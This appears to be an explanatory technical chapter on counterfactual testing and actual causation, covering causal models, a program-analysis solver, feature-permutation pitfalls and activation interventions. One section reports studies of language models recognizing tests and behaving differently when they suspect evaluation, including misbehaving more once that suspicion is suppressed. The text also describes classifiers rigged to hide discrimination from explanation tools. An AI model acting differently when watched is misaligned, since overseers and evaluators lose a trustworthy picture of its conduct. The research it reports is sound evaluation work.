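When the oracle is a structural causal model, an investigator answers each query by solving equations. This takes very little compute, because the real system doesn't have to run or crash. Anyone who doubts an answer can trace it through the equations one variable at a time. The answers apply to a real system only as far as the equations describe it correctly.

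### Building the model

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives the example of a homeowner whose front door is stuck. A normal push does not open it, but a solid push does. The house also has a sensitive alarm that any push sets off. Modeling this takes four steps.

1. **Choose the variables.** These are the push (P), whether the door opens (O) and whether the alarm sounds (A).
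2. **Choose their ranges.** O and A are each 0 or 1. P needs three values: 0 for no push, 1 for a normal push and 2 for a solid one.
3. **Draw the arrows.** The push affects the door and the alarm, so arrows run from P to O and from P to A.
4. **Write the equations.** O is 1 if P = 2, and A is 1 if P ≥ 1.

The range of P depends on what else is in the model. If the model left out the alarm, P would need only two values, one for a solid push and one for anything less. But those two values don't distinguish a normal push from no push, so no equation for A could be correct once the alarm is included.

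Once someone has chosen the variables, the equations are a matter of fact that anyone can test by experiment, for example by pushing a door and seeing what happens. No experiment can show in the same way that a set of variables is the right one.

### The broken bottle without the hits

Suppose we model Suzy and Billy's rocks with only three variables: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT) and the bottle shatters (BS). The only equation we need for the bottle is

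BS = ST ∨ BT.

This equation correctly predicts whether the bottle shatters for every combination of throws. But swapping Suzy and Billy leaves it unchanged, so no definition of causation that relies on this model can treat them differently. The two throws form a joint cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, while each is a cause by itself under the 2005 definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock use.

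The model does not record that Suzy's rock arrived first. The same equation would describe two rocks hitting at the same moment, when it would be reasonable to treat the children alike. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that to identify one event as the cause rather than its backup, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the outcome. For the bottle, this variable is whether Billy's rock hit. In a shooting with two suspects, it could be the side of the body the bullet entered.

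### Choosing variables

One of Halpern and Hitchcock's rules for choosing variables is that the values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive. We could not replace the two "hits" variables with one that equals 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, because both rocks might hit, or neither. The single variable could not represent a world in which both miss, and we need that world to identify Suzy's throw as the cause.

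Variables should also be logically independent of each other. If one variable records whether Martha said hello and another records whether she said hello loudly, a query could specify that she said hello loudly without saying hello, which is impossible.

Events at different times usually need separate variables. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "there is a fire," he camps exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he camps, so the equations have no solution. Using separate variables for the May fire and the June fire removes the contradiction.

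The right way to apply the rules is not always obvious. In another of their examples, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. The table shows whether, under the 2015 definition, throwing the switch caused the arrival.

| Variables between the switch and the arrival | Is the switch a cause? | Reason |
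|---|---|---|
| None | No | The train arrives either way |
| Train is on the left track, train is on the right track | Yes | With the switch unthrown and "on the right track" held at 0, the train is on neither track |
| Left track is blocked, right track is blocked | No | Both tracks are actually clear, so the train arrives either way |

Halpern and Hitchcock recommend the third model, because a train's presence on one track is not independent of its presence on the other. (Under the 2005 definition, even the third model makes the switch a cause, because an analyst may suppose that the right track was blocked.)

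The second model has the same equations as the model of the broken bottle when Billy is certain to throw. Keeping the train off the right track corresponds to making Billy's rock miss. So the equations alone don't justify accepting one witness and rejecting the other. We also have to know that a well-aimed rock can still miss, while a train that takes the right-hand branch is on the right track by definition.

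### The objection that the modeler decides the answer

Verdicts depend on the choice of variables, so a modeler may be able to get whatever answer is convenient. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge in *Causes and Explanations* that some readers may see this dependence as a deficiency.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective. After a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, and a sociologist the nearby pub. All three could agree on what would have happened under every intervention and still choose different variables. But the modeler must be able to defend the choice. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused a crash has to justify the model, and the other side can attack it for leaving out a relevant variable or including a meaningless intervention.

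They suggest stability as a further test. If the verdict stops changing as the modeler adds variables, that is a strong reason to accept the model. Nobody should rely on a version that suits one side while the verdict is still changing. Halpern (2014) later proved in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that, under the 2005 definition, a verdict can alternate between yes and no forever as variables are added, even if each new variable preserves all the relationships among the old ones.

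Halpern restores some stability by considering only altered worlds that are at least as normal as the actual one. With this restriction, adding a variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. However, the modeler must also decide what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeler could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative that supports the claim.

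The reply works best when the modeler publishes the variables and equations, because critics can see exactly where they disagree. It is weaker when someone with a stake in the verdict builds the model and reports only the verdict. An investigator can at least run the same queries on two or three defensible models and report any verdicts that change.

### Missing and false arrows

A modeler can also draw the arrows incorrectly. Reyd and colleagues measured how such errors affect their backward search, which uses the causal graph to decide where to look. They ran the search on their 300 small random models, using graphs with arrows added or removed.

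| Graph given to the search | Models solved exactly | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 938 |
| One false parent added per variable | 100% | 1,256 |
| Two false parents added per variable | 100% | 2,342 |
| Up to one true parent removed per variable | 40% | 256 |
| Up to two true parents removed per variable | 14% | 58 |

The broken bottle example shows why the two errors have different effects. Suppose the graph contains a false arrow from Billy's throw to Suzy's hit. After identifying Suzy's hit as a cause, the search tests both throws instead of only Suzy's. It needs six queries rather than four, but it still finds the right causes because the extra queries show that changing Billy's throw makes no difference.

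Now suppose the graph lacks the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. Suzy's hit is then the bottle's only parent in the graph, so the search never tries holding Billy's miss fixed. When it makes Suzy's rock miss, Billy's rock breaks the bottle, and the search ends after one query without finding a cause. The low query counts in the last two rows are therefore a sign of failure rather than efficiency.

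In this experiment, Reyd and colleagues changed only the graph, so the oracle still used the correct equations. In a handwritten model, a missing arrow usually means a wrong equation as well, so the oracle's answers will also be wrong. For example, a modeler might forget that Billy's rock can hit only if Suzy's has not, and write BH = BT. In that model both rocks hit, and Billy's throw becomes part of a joint cause.

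A cautious modeler should therefore include doubtful arrows in the graph, provided that they do not create a loop. There should not be too many, because more parents mean more options to test. A false parent does no harm if the equation gives it no effect, but an incorrect effect can produce a false cause. Where possible, the modeler should test a doubtful effect on the real system before writing it into an equation.

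### Models translated from engineering documents

Engineers have often already drawn diagrams that resemble causal models. A fault tree shows which combinations of component failures would make a system fail, and an attack tree shows the ways an attacker could reach a goal. Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causality Canvas*, built an open-source tool that converts these diagrams into causal models, turning each event into a yes-or-no variable and the AND and OR connections into equations. The investigator then sets the context from logs or witness reports and asks whether a suspected event was an actual cause. The tool can check this in under six seconds for a model with 8,000 nodes.

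These diagrams usually describe what could go wrong in general, so they rarely show which of two failures takes priority when both occur. Ibrahim and colleagues add this by hand. If failure P preempts failure Q, they add "and not P" to Q's equation, just as Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not.

The researchers tried the tool on real flight logs from small drones. They started with a fault tree and added priorities based on the drone's control loop. In one case, the software that plans the drone's path and the software that follows it had both failed, and the drone lost altitude. The tool identified the path-following failure as the cause. This result followed directly from the researchers' earlier rule that path-following failures preempt path-planning failures. They could not check whether it was correct because the logs did not record the true causes.

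The logs also limited which causes the tool could find. The researchers set some events, such as a push from the wind, to "did not happen" when the drone had no sensor to record them, so the tool could never identify them as causes.

Their largest example was the 2002 midair collision near Überlingen, Germany. Earlier investigators had drawn a graph of 95 factors from the official reports. Ibrahim and colleagues turned each factor into a variable and decided by hand whether its causes should combine with AND or OR. They also decided that an air traffic control failure should preempt a failure of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, and that the controller's exceptional workload should preempt more ordinary factors, such as crossing routes.

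The tool found a minimal cause with 14 parts, mostly events that delayed the controller's intervention. This matched the immediate cause in the official report, but the match is weak evidence for the method because the graph came from the same reports and the added priorities favored factors on the controller's side. Because the cause is minimal, changing any 13 of its parts would not have been enough to change the outcome in the model. That result depends heavily on which factors the researchers joined with OR.

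### Answering questions with a logical solver

When the system is a computer program, its code already contains the equations. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), Judson, Elacqua and colleagues built soid, a tool that extracts them automatically. The investigator supplies the program, the logged inputs at a critical moment, a range of alternative inputs, and the behavior in question. The tool then works in two stages.

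1. **Symbolic execution.** It runs the program with symbols in place of some input values. Whenever the program could branch, the tool follows each possible path and records the conditions that lead there. The result is a logical formula that relates inputs to decisions.
2. **Solving.** A program called Z3 searches for input values that satisfy the formula and the investigator's conditions.

Suppose a car enters an intersection if the gap in traffic is more than 5 meters and stops otherwise. The formula is

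(gap > 5 ∧ go = 1) ∨ (gap ≤ 5 ∧ go = 0).

The actual gap was 8 meters, and the car went. An investigator asks whether it *would* have gone at every gap from 4 to 10 meters. The solver looks for a gap in that range with go = 0 and finds a counterexample, such as 4.5, so the answer is no. If the range were 6 to 10 meters, the solver would find no counterexample, which would prove that the car would have gone at every gap in the range. The investigator can also ask whether the car *might* have stopped, and the solver will return an example if there is one.

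A single query to soid can therefore cover infinitely many interventions, whereas rerunning the car or a simulator could test only one gap at a time.

### Three cars and a medical program

Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way entered an intersection because another car was signaling a right turn, but the other car went straight. They had trained three versions of the first car's decision model. The "standard" version was rewarded for speed and penalized heavily for crashing, the "impatient" version was rewarded only for speed, and the "pathological" version was rewarded mainly for causing crashes. All three moved into the intersection, so the crash alone wasn't enough to tell them apart.

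| Version | Would it move whatever the other car signaled? | Would it move whatever the other car signaled, from any position in a chosen range? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes |
| Pathological | Yes | No |
| Time per query | About 8 seconds | 166 to 220 seconds |

Together, the two answers distinguish all three versions. The impatient car always moves. The pathological car ignores the signal but waits when the other car is in certain positions, which is consistent with waiting for a chance to crash. The answers describe behavior, so an investigator still has to judge whether another explanation fits them equally well.

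The second test involved a program that used a decision tree to classify people's health risk. The program expected weight in kilograms and height in meters but received pounds and inches, so it calculated a body mass index (BMI) about 703 times too low and classified a high-risk person as low-risk. The tool took about four seconds to confirm that some other weight would have changed the classification. That answer alone does not identify the mistake, but the example weight could be a strong clue, because reaching a given BMI would take a weight about 703 times too large. The decision tree was correct, so someone who examined only the tree would have missed the problem.

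### Limits of the solver

The guarantee covers the program's decision at one moment, not what happens afterward. The tool has no model of the road or the other drivers, so it can prove that the car would have stopped but not that stopping would have prevented the crash. An investigator would need to pass the altered decision to a simulator or another model of the surroundings to test whether it would have.

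The tool also assumes the program is deterministic, and the investigator has to set a time limit for the decision in case the program runs forever. Allowing the other car's position to vary over a continuous range raised the number of possible paths from 3 to 19 and multiplied the total time by 20 to 30. Adding an irrelevant third car left the number of paths at 3 but roughly doubled the time, because the formulas became longer.

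Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work and suggested using specialized network-verification tools for them. This is a serious restriction because many of the systems people most want to explain depend on such networks. A later release of soid added support for C++ programs and lets developers connect tools for other languages. It also added two more drivers to the crash scenario, including a "defensive" one that avoids the collision.

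### How far a simple model can depart from the system

According to *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), a common problem in explainable AI is that the only available causal model is too complicated for people to understand. A simpler model is easier to use, but its answers may differ from those of the detailed one.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines how large the difference can be. The definition needs a function τ that summarizes each state of the detailed model as a state of the simple one, and a list of allowed interventions. The list is needed because some interventions, such as changing a gas's temperature in the ideal gas law while holding its pressure and volume constant, have no clear counterpart.

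For any allowed intervention, we can get a result in the simple model's terms in two ways. We can intervene on the detailed model and summarize the result with τ, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model. If the two results always match, the simple model is an exact abstraction. If they differ, we measure the distance between them for every allowed intervention and context. The simple model is an approximate abstraction within α if the largest distance is at most α.

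Suppose a car has front and rear brakes, each with a force from 0 to 10, and its stopping distance in meters is

D = 60 − 2.2 × front − 1.8 × rear.

A simpler model uses only the total force and predicts D = 60 − 2 × total. An obstacle stands 41 meters away.

| Front | Rear | Total | Detailed model | Simple model | Does the car actually hit the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 38 m | 40 m | No |
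| 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 m | 40 m | No |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 42 m | 40 m | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 37.6 m | 36 m | No |

The predictions differ by 0.2 times the difference between the two forces, so the largest error is 2 meters and α is 2. With a total force of 10, the simple model predicts that the car will stop 1 meter short of the obstacle. That margin is smaller than α, so the prediction can be wrong, as the third row shows. With a total force of 12, the predicted margin is 5 meters, which is larger than α, so the car will stop in time however the force is divided.

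The list of allowed interventions matters as much as the equations. If the car's design keeps the two forces within 2 units of each other, α falls to 0.4 meters, and the 1-meter margin becomes large enough. If an investigator later tests a failure of the front brakes alone, that intervention is not on the list, and the investigator can no longer rely on the smaller α.

Two models can identify different actual causes even when α is 0. If we allow interventions only on the throws, the three-variable model of the bottle is an exact abstraction of the five-variable one, because both always predict the same outcome for the bottle. Yet only the larger model can single out Suzy's throw as the cause. A simplified model must therefore keep any variables that might be needed as witnesses, even if it predicts the outcome perfectly without them.

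## Tests that put the system in situations it would never meet

Simulators and handwritten models can give wrong answers because they differ from the real system. Testing the real system avoids this problem, but a test can still put it in a situation it would never otherwise meet. The answer is then true of the system, but we may learn little from it about how the system normally produces its output.

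Halpern's definition makes it hard to avoid situations the system would never meet, because it lets an investigator change some variables while holding others at their actual values. Variables that normally change together then no longer do, as when Suzy does not throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still misses.

### Two inputs that always match

Suppose a bank approves a loan when a model's score is at least 50. The model receives the applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, from both the application form (F) and the tax office (T). F and T are equal in every record the bank holds.

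Four models fit these records equally well. One uses only F, one uses only T, one uses the lower of the two, and one uses the higher. The models give any real applicant the same score, so no test on real applicants can distinguish them. All four approve an applicant with an income of 60. An investigator then changes the inputs to find out why.

| Score | F changed to 30 | T changed to 30 | Both changed to 30 | Actual causes of the approval |
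|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Rejected | Approved | Rejected | F |
| T | Approved | Rejected | Rejected | T |
| Lower of F and T | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | F and T, each by itself |
| Higher of F and T | Approved | Approved | Rejected | F and T jointly |

Every entry is correct, but the differences between the models come entirely from applicants whose two figures disagree, and the bank has never had such an applicant.

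A causal model of the inputs removes some of the differences between the models' results. If the bank copies T from F, T has the equation T = F, and changing F also changes T. F is then a cause under all four models. Their results still differ for T, because changing T alone means overriding its equation.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* measured the effect of links between inputs on a neural network that selects which households receiving US food assistance to review. The network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and ten of them are determined by the other ten. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" must be 1 if the household has an elderly member. A test that treats the inputs as independent can set it to 0 even when the household has an elderly member.

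Treating all 20 inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50. When the researchers repeated each change and let the ten derived inputs update, the change no longer altered the network's decision in 14.9% of cases, so the supposed cause was spurious. This rate comes from only 11 distinct household profiles and a simplified version of the regulations, so it may not apply to other systems.

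### Shuffled features

Statisticians encountered this problem long before anyone applied actual causation to neural networks. In 2001, Leo Breiman proposed measuring how much a model relies on an input by shuffling that input's values among the records and checking how much worse the predictions get. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch argued that shuffling is misleading when inputs are correlated. For example, if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men.

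Hooker and Mentch traced the error using a simple case in which the outcome equals x₁ plus a little noise. A second input, x₂, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In almost all the data, both inputs are low or both are high, so a tree can split the records on either one with similar success. Shuffling creates points with a low x₁ and a high x₂, where some trees predict from the low records and others from the high ones. Shuffling therefore makes x₂ look important, although the forest relies on it mainly in a region with almost no data.

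In a larger test with ten inputs, x₁ and x₂ were correlated and had the same true weight as three other inputs. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above those three, and often above an input with a larger weight. With linear regression, the order stayed correct because a straight line continues in the same way beyond the data.

Even a regression model can fail when it includes products of inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on Boston house prices, which average 22.5 in the dataset's units. For a house with a predicted value of 6, SHAP calculated that the tax input contributed 448. The calculation used the model's predictions for hypothetical houses, one of which had a predicted value of −1,000.

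Image classifiers have a similar fault, related to the choice of neutral value. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking unimportant parts of medical images pushes predictions toward "healthy" even when the tumor remains visible. The problem also affects tests of explanations. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common tests, which delete or blur pixels, often distinguished poorly between valid explanations and random ones.

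### A biased model that looks fair

In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this weakness. They built classifiers that discriminated against real people but looked fair when examined with LIME and SHAP. Each classifier used a protected attribute such as race when an input resembled real data, and a harmless feature when the input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on artificial inputs, so they identified the harmless feature as the important one.

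*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) found that the same trick also works against two popular measures of explanation quality, both of which alter inputs. (A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well, like the bank's four models.) Checking one perturbation test with another therefore offers little protection if both use the same kind of artificial input.

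### Keeping the altered inputs realistic

The obvious remedy is to change an input only in ways that fit the others. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Convert each input to a bell-curve scale according to its rank in the data.
2. Predict the chosen input from all the others.
3. Shuffle only the part that this prediction fails to explain, and add it back.
4. Convert the result to the original scale.

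The altered records provably follow the same distribution as the real ones if a statistical model called a Gaussian copula describes how the inputs depend on each other. On the house-price regression, using these records cut the importance of one input, ZN, from about 220 to 0.72.

However, a second method by the same researchers, with a similar guarantee, put the importance of ZN at 54. The two methods disagree by a factor of 75, so at least one of them must be unreliable here. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general objection that keeping changes realistic requires an additional model of the data, and that someone has to verify that model too.

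Another approach corrects the probabilities a classifier gives for altered inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) shows that these probabilities are often badly wrong and recalibrates them. This makes them more trustworthy, but the classifier is still tested on inputs it would not normally receive.

### When an unnatural input is the right test

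Realistic shuffling also changes what the test measures. It measures only the information that an input adds to the others, and correlated inputs add little. In the ten-input test, raising the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 0.9 cut the true importance of each under realistic shuffling from 0.167 to 0.033, although their weights in the equation stayed the same. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that switching to realistic shuffling changes the method's meaning and can, in the worst case, break it.

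For the bank's models, T always equals F, so the only realistic value for F is the one it already has. Realistic shuffling therefore gives F an importance of zero in all four models, including the one that uses only F. Borgonovo and colleagues note that with unrestricted shuffling, the corresponding measure is zero only if the model ignores the input.

This is a strong argument for using unnatural inputs to find out what the model computes. An auditor has to separate a forbidden input from its substitutes to tell whether the model uses it. An engineer may also want to know what would happen if the tax office sent a wrong figure, which the bank's records cannot show.

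The argument is much weaker when we want to know why real applicants get the decisions they do. The biased classifiers from 2020 behave differently on real and artificial inputs, so a correct answer about artificial inputs gives a false picture of how they treat people.

### Interventions inside a neural network

Researchers also intervene on a neural network's activations, the numbers its units pass from layer to layer. They might copy some activations from one run into another, or add a pattern they believe represents a concept, to see whether the output changes. Even copying can put the network in a state that no input would produce, because the combined values come from different runs.

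Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common intervention methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and found that all of them pushed networks away from their natural states. To show why this can mislead, they built a three-unit network. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. It has two natural states for class A and two for class B.

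To find out how the network represents class A, a researcher might calculate the average difference between the A states and the B states, and add it to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
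| B, second, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states switch to class A, so the experiment appears to succeed. But the first switches only because of unit 3, which is never active in a natural state. Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a route like this, which produces the expected output but which the network never uses in a natural state.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only later. In an extended version of the network, the changed state still leads to class A in some contexts, but it leads to a third class when another signal rises above 0.75. An unaltered network would not respond that way to a signal of 0.8. Nobody can test every context, so a researcher could easily miss this effect.

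Some unnatural states are harmless. If later layers don't use the part of the state that changed, the output stays the same, and a researcher might make such a change to confirm this. Grant and colleagues conclude that the harm from an unnatural state depends on what the researcher is claiming. Such a state may be enough to show that a pattern can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally uses that pattern.

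One correction is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In the example, this silences unit 3 and the class no longer switches, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the unnatural state produced the effect. But the network never reaches the corrected state either. That state lies halfway between the two natural A states, yet its total is 0, so the network does not assign it to class A.

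Their main proposal adds a penalty during the search for a pattern when an altered state is far from the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In a small artificial task, it cut the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. Reducing the distance lowers the risk but does not rule out hidden pathways, and the researchers have no general way to identify which departures from natural states are harmful.

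### Allowing only normal alternatives

Halpern and Hitchcock propose a more general remedy, which is to count only altered worlds that are at least as normal as the actual one. In the bank's case, a world where F and T disagree is less normal than the actual one, so the investigator can change the two figures only together. Under all four models, F and T then jointly caused the approval.

That is a sensible explanation for the applicant, but it hides a difference the bank's engineers may care about. The restriction can also remove a witness the investigator needs. If a world in which Billy's well-aimed rock misses ranks as abnormal, Suzy's throw is a cause only in combination with Billy's, which is the verdict the witness was meant to avoid.

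### Allowing only feasible alternatives

Investigations often end with a judgment about what a person or an organization should have done. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, show how an impossible intervention can lead to unfair blame. An automated system sounds an alarm, and a human operator can prevent an accident by aborting the process. Let A be 1 if the alarm sounds, T be 1 if there is enough time to respond, H be 1 if the human aborts and B be 1 if the accident happens:

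- H = A ∧ T
- B = ¬H

The alarm sounded, but there was not enough time to abort, so A = 1 and T = 0. Forcing H to 1 prevents the accident, which makes the human's failure to abort a but-for cause even though the human had no opportunity to abort. It would be more useful to ask why there was so little time. The reason might be the speed of the automation or the design of the alarm.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore accept an alternative only if the agent could have reached it through a sequence of available actions. Each action uses resources such as time or budget, and a rule determines whether the action is available based on what the agent could observe. Agents can also act as a group, which matters when no individual has enough authority.

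The extra rules take work to write, and each can be wrong. Deciding whether a feasible sequence of limited length exists is also NP-complete. A more basic objection is that feasibility concerns responsibility more than causation. The accident depended on nobody aborting, and an engineer might use that fact to justify an automatic abort. An investigator can report the cause and state separately whether anyone could have changed it.

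### Changing earlier conditions

The third remedy, from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), keeps all the causal laws and changes earlier conditions instead of forcing values. To lower F for the bank's applicant, an investigator would suppose that the applicant had earned less. Both figures would then fall, and all four models would reject the application.

The difficulty is that many different histories can lead to the same change. Suppose Y = X + U and Z = X + Y − 1. If X and U are both 1, then Y and Z are both 2. We want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3.

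| Method | X | U | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force Y to 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtrack by changing U | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtrack by changing X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtrack by changing both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Forcing the value gives one answer, while backtracking gives a range unless the investigator also specifies how likely each history is.

Backtracking can also identify the wrong event as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies it to the broken bottle. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy does not throw, Suzy does not throw either, perhaps because the two children only throw together. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause, even though his rock never touched the bottle. Forcing only Billy's throw to 0 avoids this mistake because it breaks the normal link between the children.

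### AI models that recognize a test

Language models add a further complication because they can detect that a situation is artificial and respond to that. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model can behave better because it predicts that someone is checking, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

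The scores depend partly on the comparison material. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by others, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts. The benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it would think about this unprompted or act on it.

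Evidence is mixed on whether models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research described an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model less likely to mention being tested and more likely to misbehave. Research that Goodfire, an interpretability company, published with UK AISI in May 2026 found that newer open-weight models are more likely to mention being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

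Other results suggest weaker or less consistent effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it studied the behavior change in depth in only one model.

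Part of the disagreement may come from treating all tests alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compared cases in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions with cases in which it described the user as testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the ability cases, so an average over both kinds could show almost no effect.

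### What recognition does to a counterfactual test

An edit to a scenario can change both the fact the investigator meant to change and the model's belief about whether the situation is real. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 40% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 5% when it believes it is in a test. In the original scenario, it believes it is in a test in 10% of runs. The investigator then adds a clumsy sentence that raises this to 80% but affects the agent in no other way.

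| Scenario | Suspects a test | Takes the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 36.5% |
| Edited | 80% | 12% |

The harmful action becomes only a third as common, but any equally clumsy sentence would have had the same effect, so the investigator could wrongly credit the new sentence's content. A placebo replay would not reveal this mistake. The investigator needs a control edit that looks just as artificial but contains nothing relevant, and should compare how often the model suspects a test in each version.

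That suspicion is difficult to measure. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that a model may change its behavior without mentioning a test, so reading its output is not enough. Researchers can instead translate the model's internal activity into text. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, such translations show suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often after researchers make the inputs more realistic. Both patterns are expected, but nobody can check the translations against what the model believes.

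The natural remedy is to make the scenario more convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the setting. If a model still treats the scenario as a possible test, researchers with access to its internals can try to suppress that response directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

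That success is encouraging because the researchers knew how the model was supposed to behave outside tests, which they would not know for an ordinary model. Suppressing suspicion also changes the model's activations, so it could alter the behavior by putting the model in an unnatural state rather than by removing its suspicion. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In one example, reducing a model's awareness of a test made it carry out a harmful request that it had refused, and in another, increasing the awareness did the same.

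## How wrong answers become wrong causes, and how to combine oracles

Every kind of oracle gives some wrong answers. A simulated car may brake too weakly, a replayed agent may succeed by luck, and a handwritten model may lack a causal arrow. A search for causes uses each answer to decide what to test next, so one wrong answer can affect many later queries.

To make the effects easy to count, suppose a failure could depend on 20 yes-or-no variables, and its only cause is a pair of them, A and B. Changing both cancels the failure, whatever happens to the other 18, but changing only one of them or neither does not. Holding variables at their actual values makes no difference, so we can ignore witnesses.

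An investigator tests each of 20 variables alone and then each pair. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so this takes 210 queries. A perfect oracle would report that one of the 210 interventions cancels the failure and the other 209 do not.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the oracle wrongly reports that changing a third variable, C, cancels the failure. The search then wrongly lists C as a cause. It also skips the 19 pairs that contain C, because it discards any set that includes a cause it has already found. Skipping them adds no further error, since none of them is a cause.

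The same mistake about A is worse. The search reports A as a cause by itself and never tests A and B together, so the investigator has a false cause and B is missing from the results.

The oracle can also wrongly report that the failure still occurs when A and B both change. A search that stops at pairs then finds no cause. A search that continues will test the 18 triples that contain both A and B, and may report each as a joint cause, even though the third member is unnecessary. Testing such a triple on the real system would not expose the mistake, because changing all three members does cancel the failure. The investigator would also have to test the smaller sets inside the triple.

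Some wrong answers come from how an investigator judges the outcome. Shah warns that using a language model to decide whether a bad outcome occurred adds the model's own errors, and recommends fixed rules for any result that people need to trust.

### How many false causes to expect

Suppose a simulator wrongly reports cancellation for 2% of the interventions that do not cancel the failure. Suppose also that these errors are independent and that the simulator makes no other errors.

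The 20 single variables produce 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 false causes on average. There are 189 pairs besides the true one, and the search tests a pair only if it has not already counted either member as a cause. A pair has a 0.98², or about 0.96, chance of being tested, so the pairs produce about 189 × 0.96 × 0.02 = 3.6 false causes, which brings the total to about four.

The chance that the simulator wrongly reports A alone or B alone as a cause is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. In those cases the search never tests the true pair.

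This simulator is right about 98% of the time, yet about four of the five causes it reports are false. Almost none of the candidates are causes, so even a small error rate produces more false causes than there are true ones. A deeper search would make this worse, because testing the 1,140 triples would add about 20 more false causes.

### Random and systematic error

Repeating queries helps only if the errors are random, so that each run has its own 2% chance of being wrong. An investigator could then run every query three times and accept the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three runs are, which has a probability of

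3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012.

The expected number of false causes falls from four to about 0.25. Repeating only the five or so queries that returned a cancellation takes even less work, since each false cancellation has a 2% chance of recurring.

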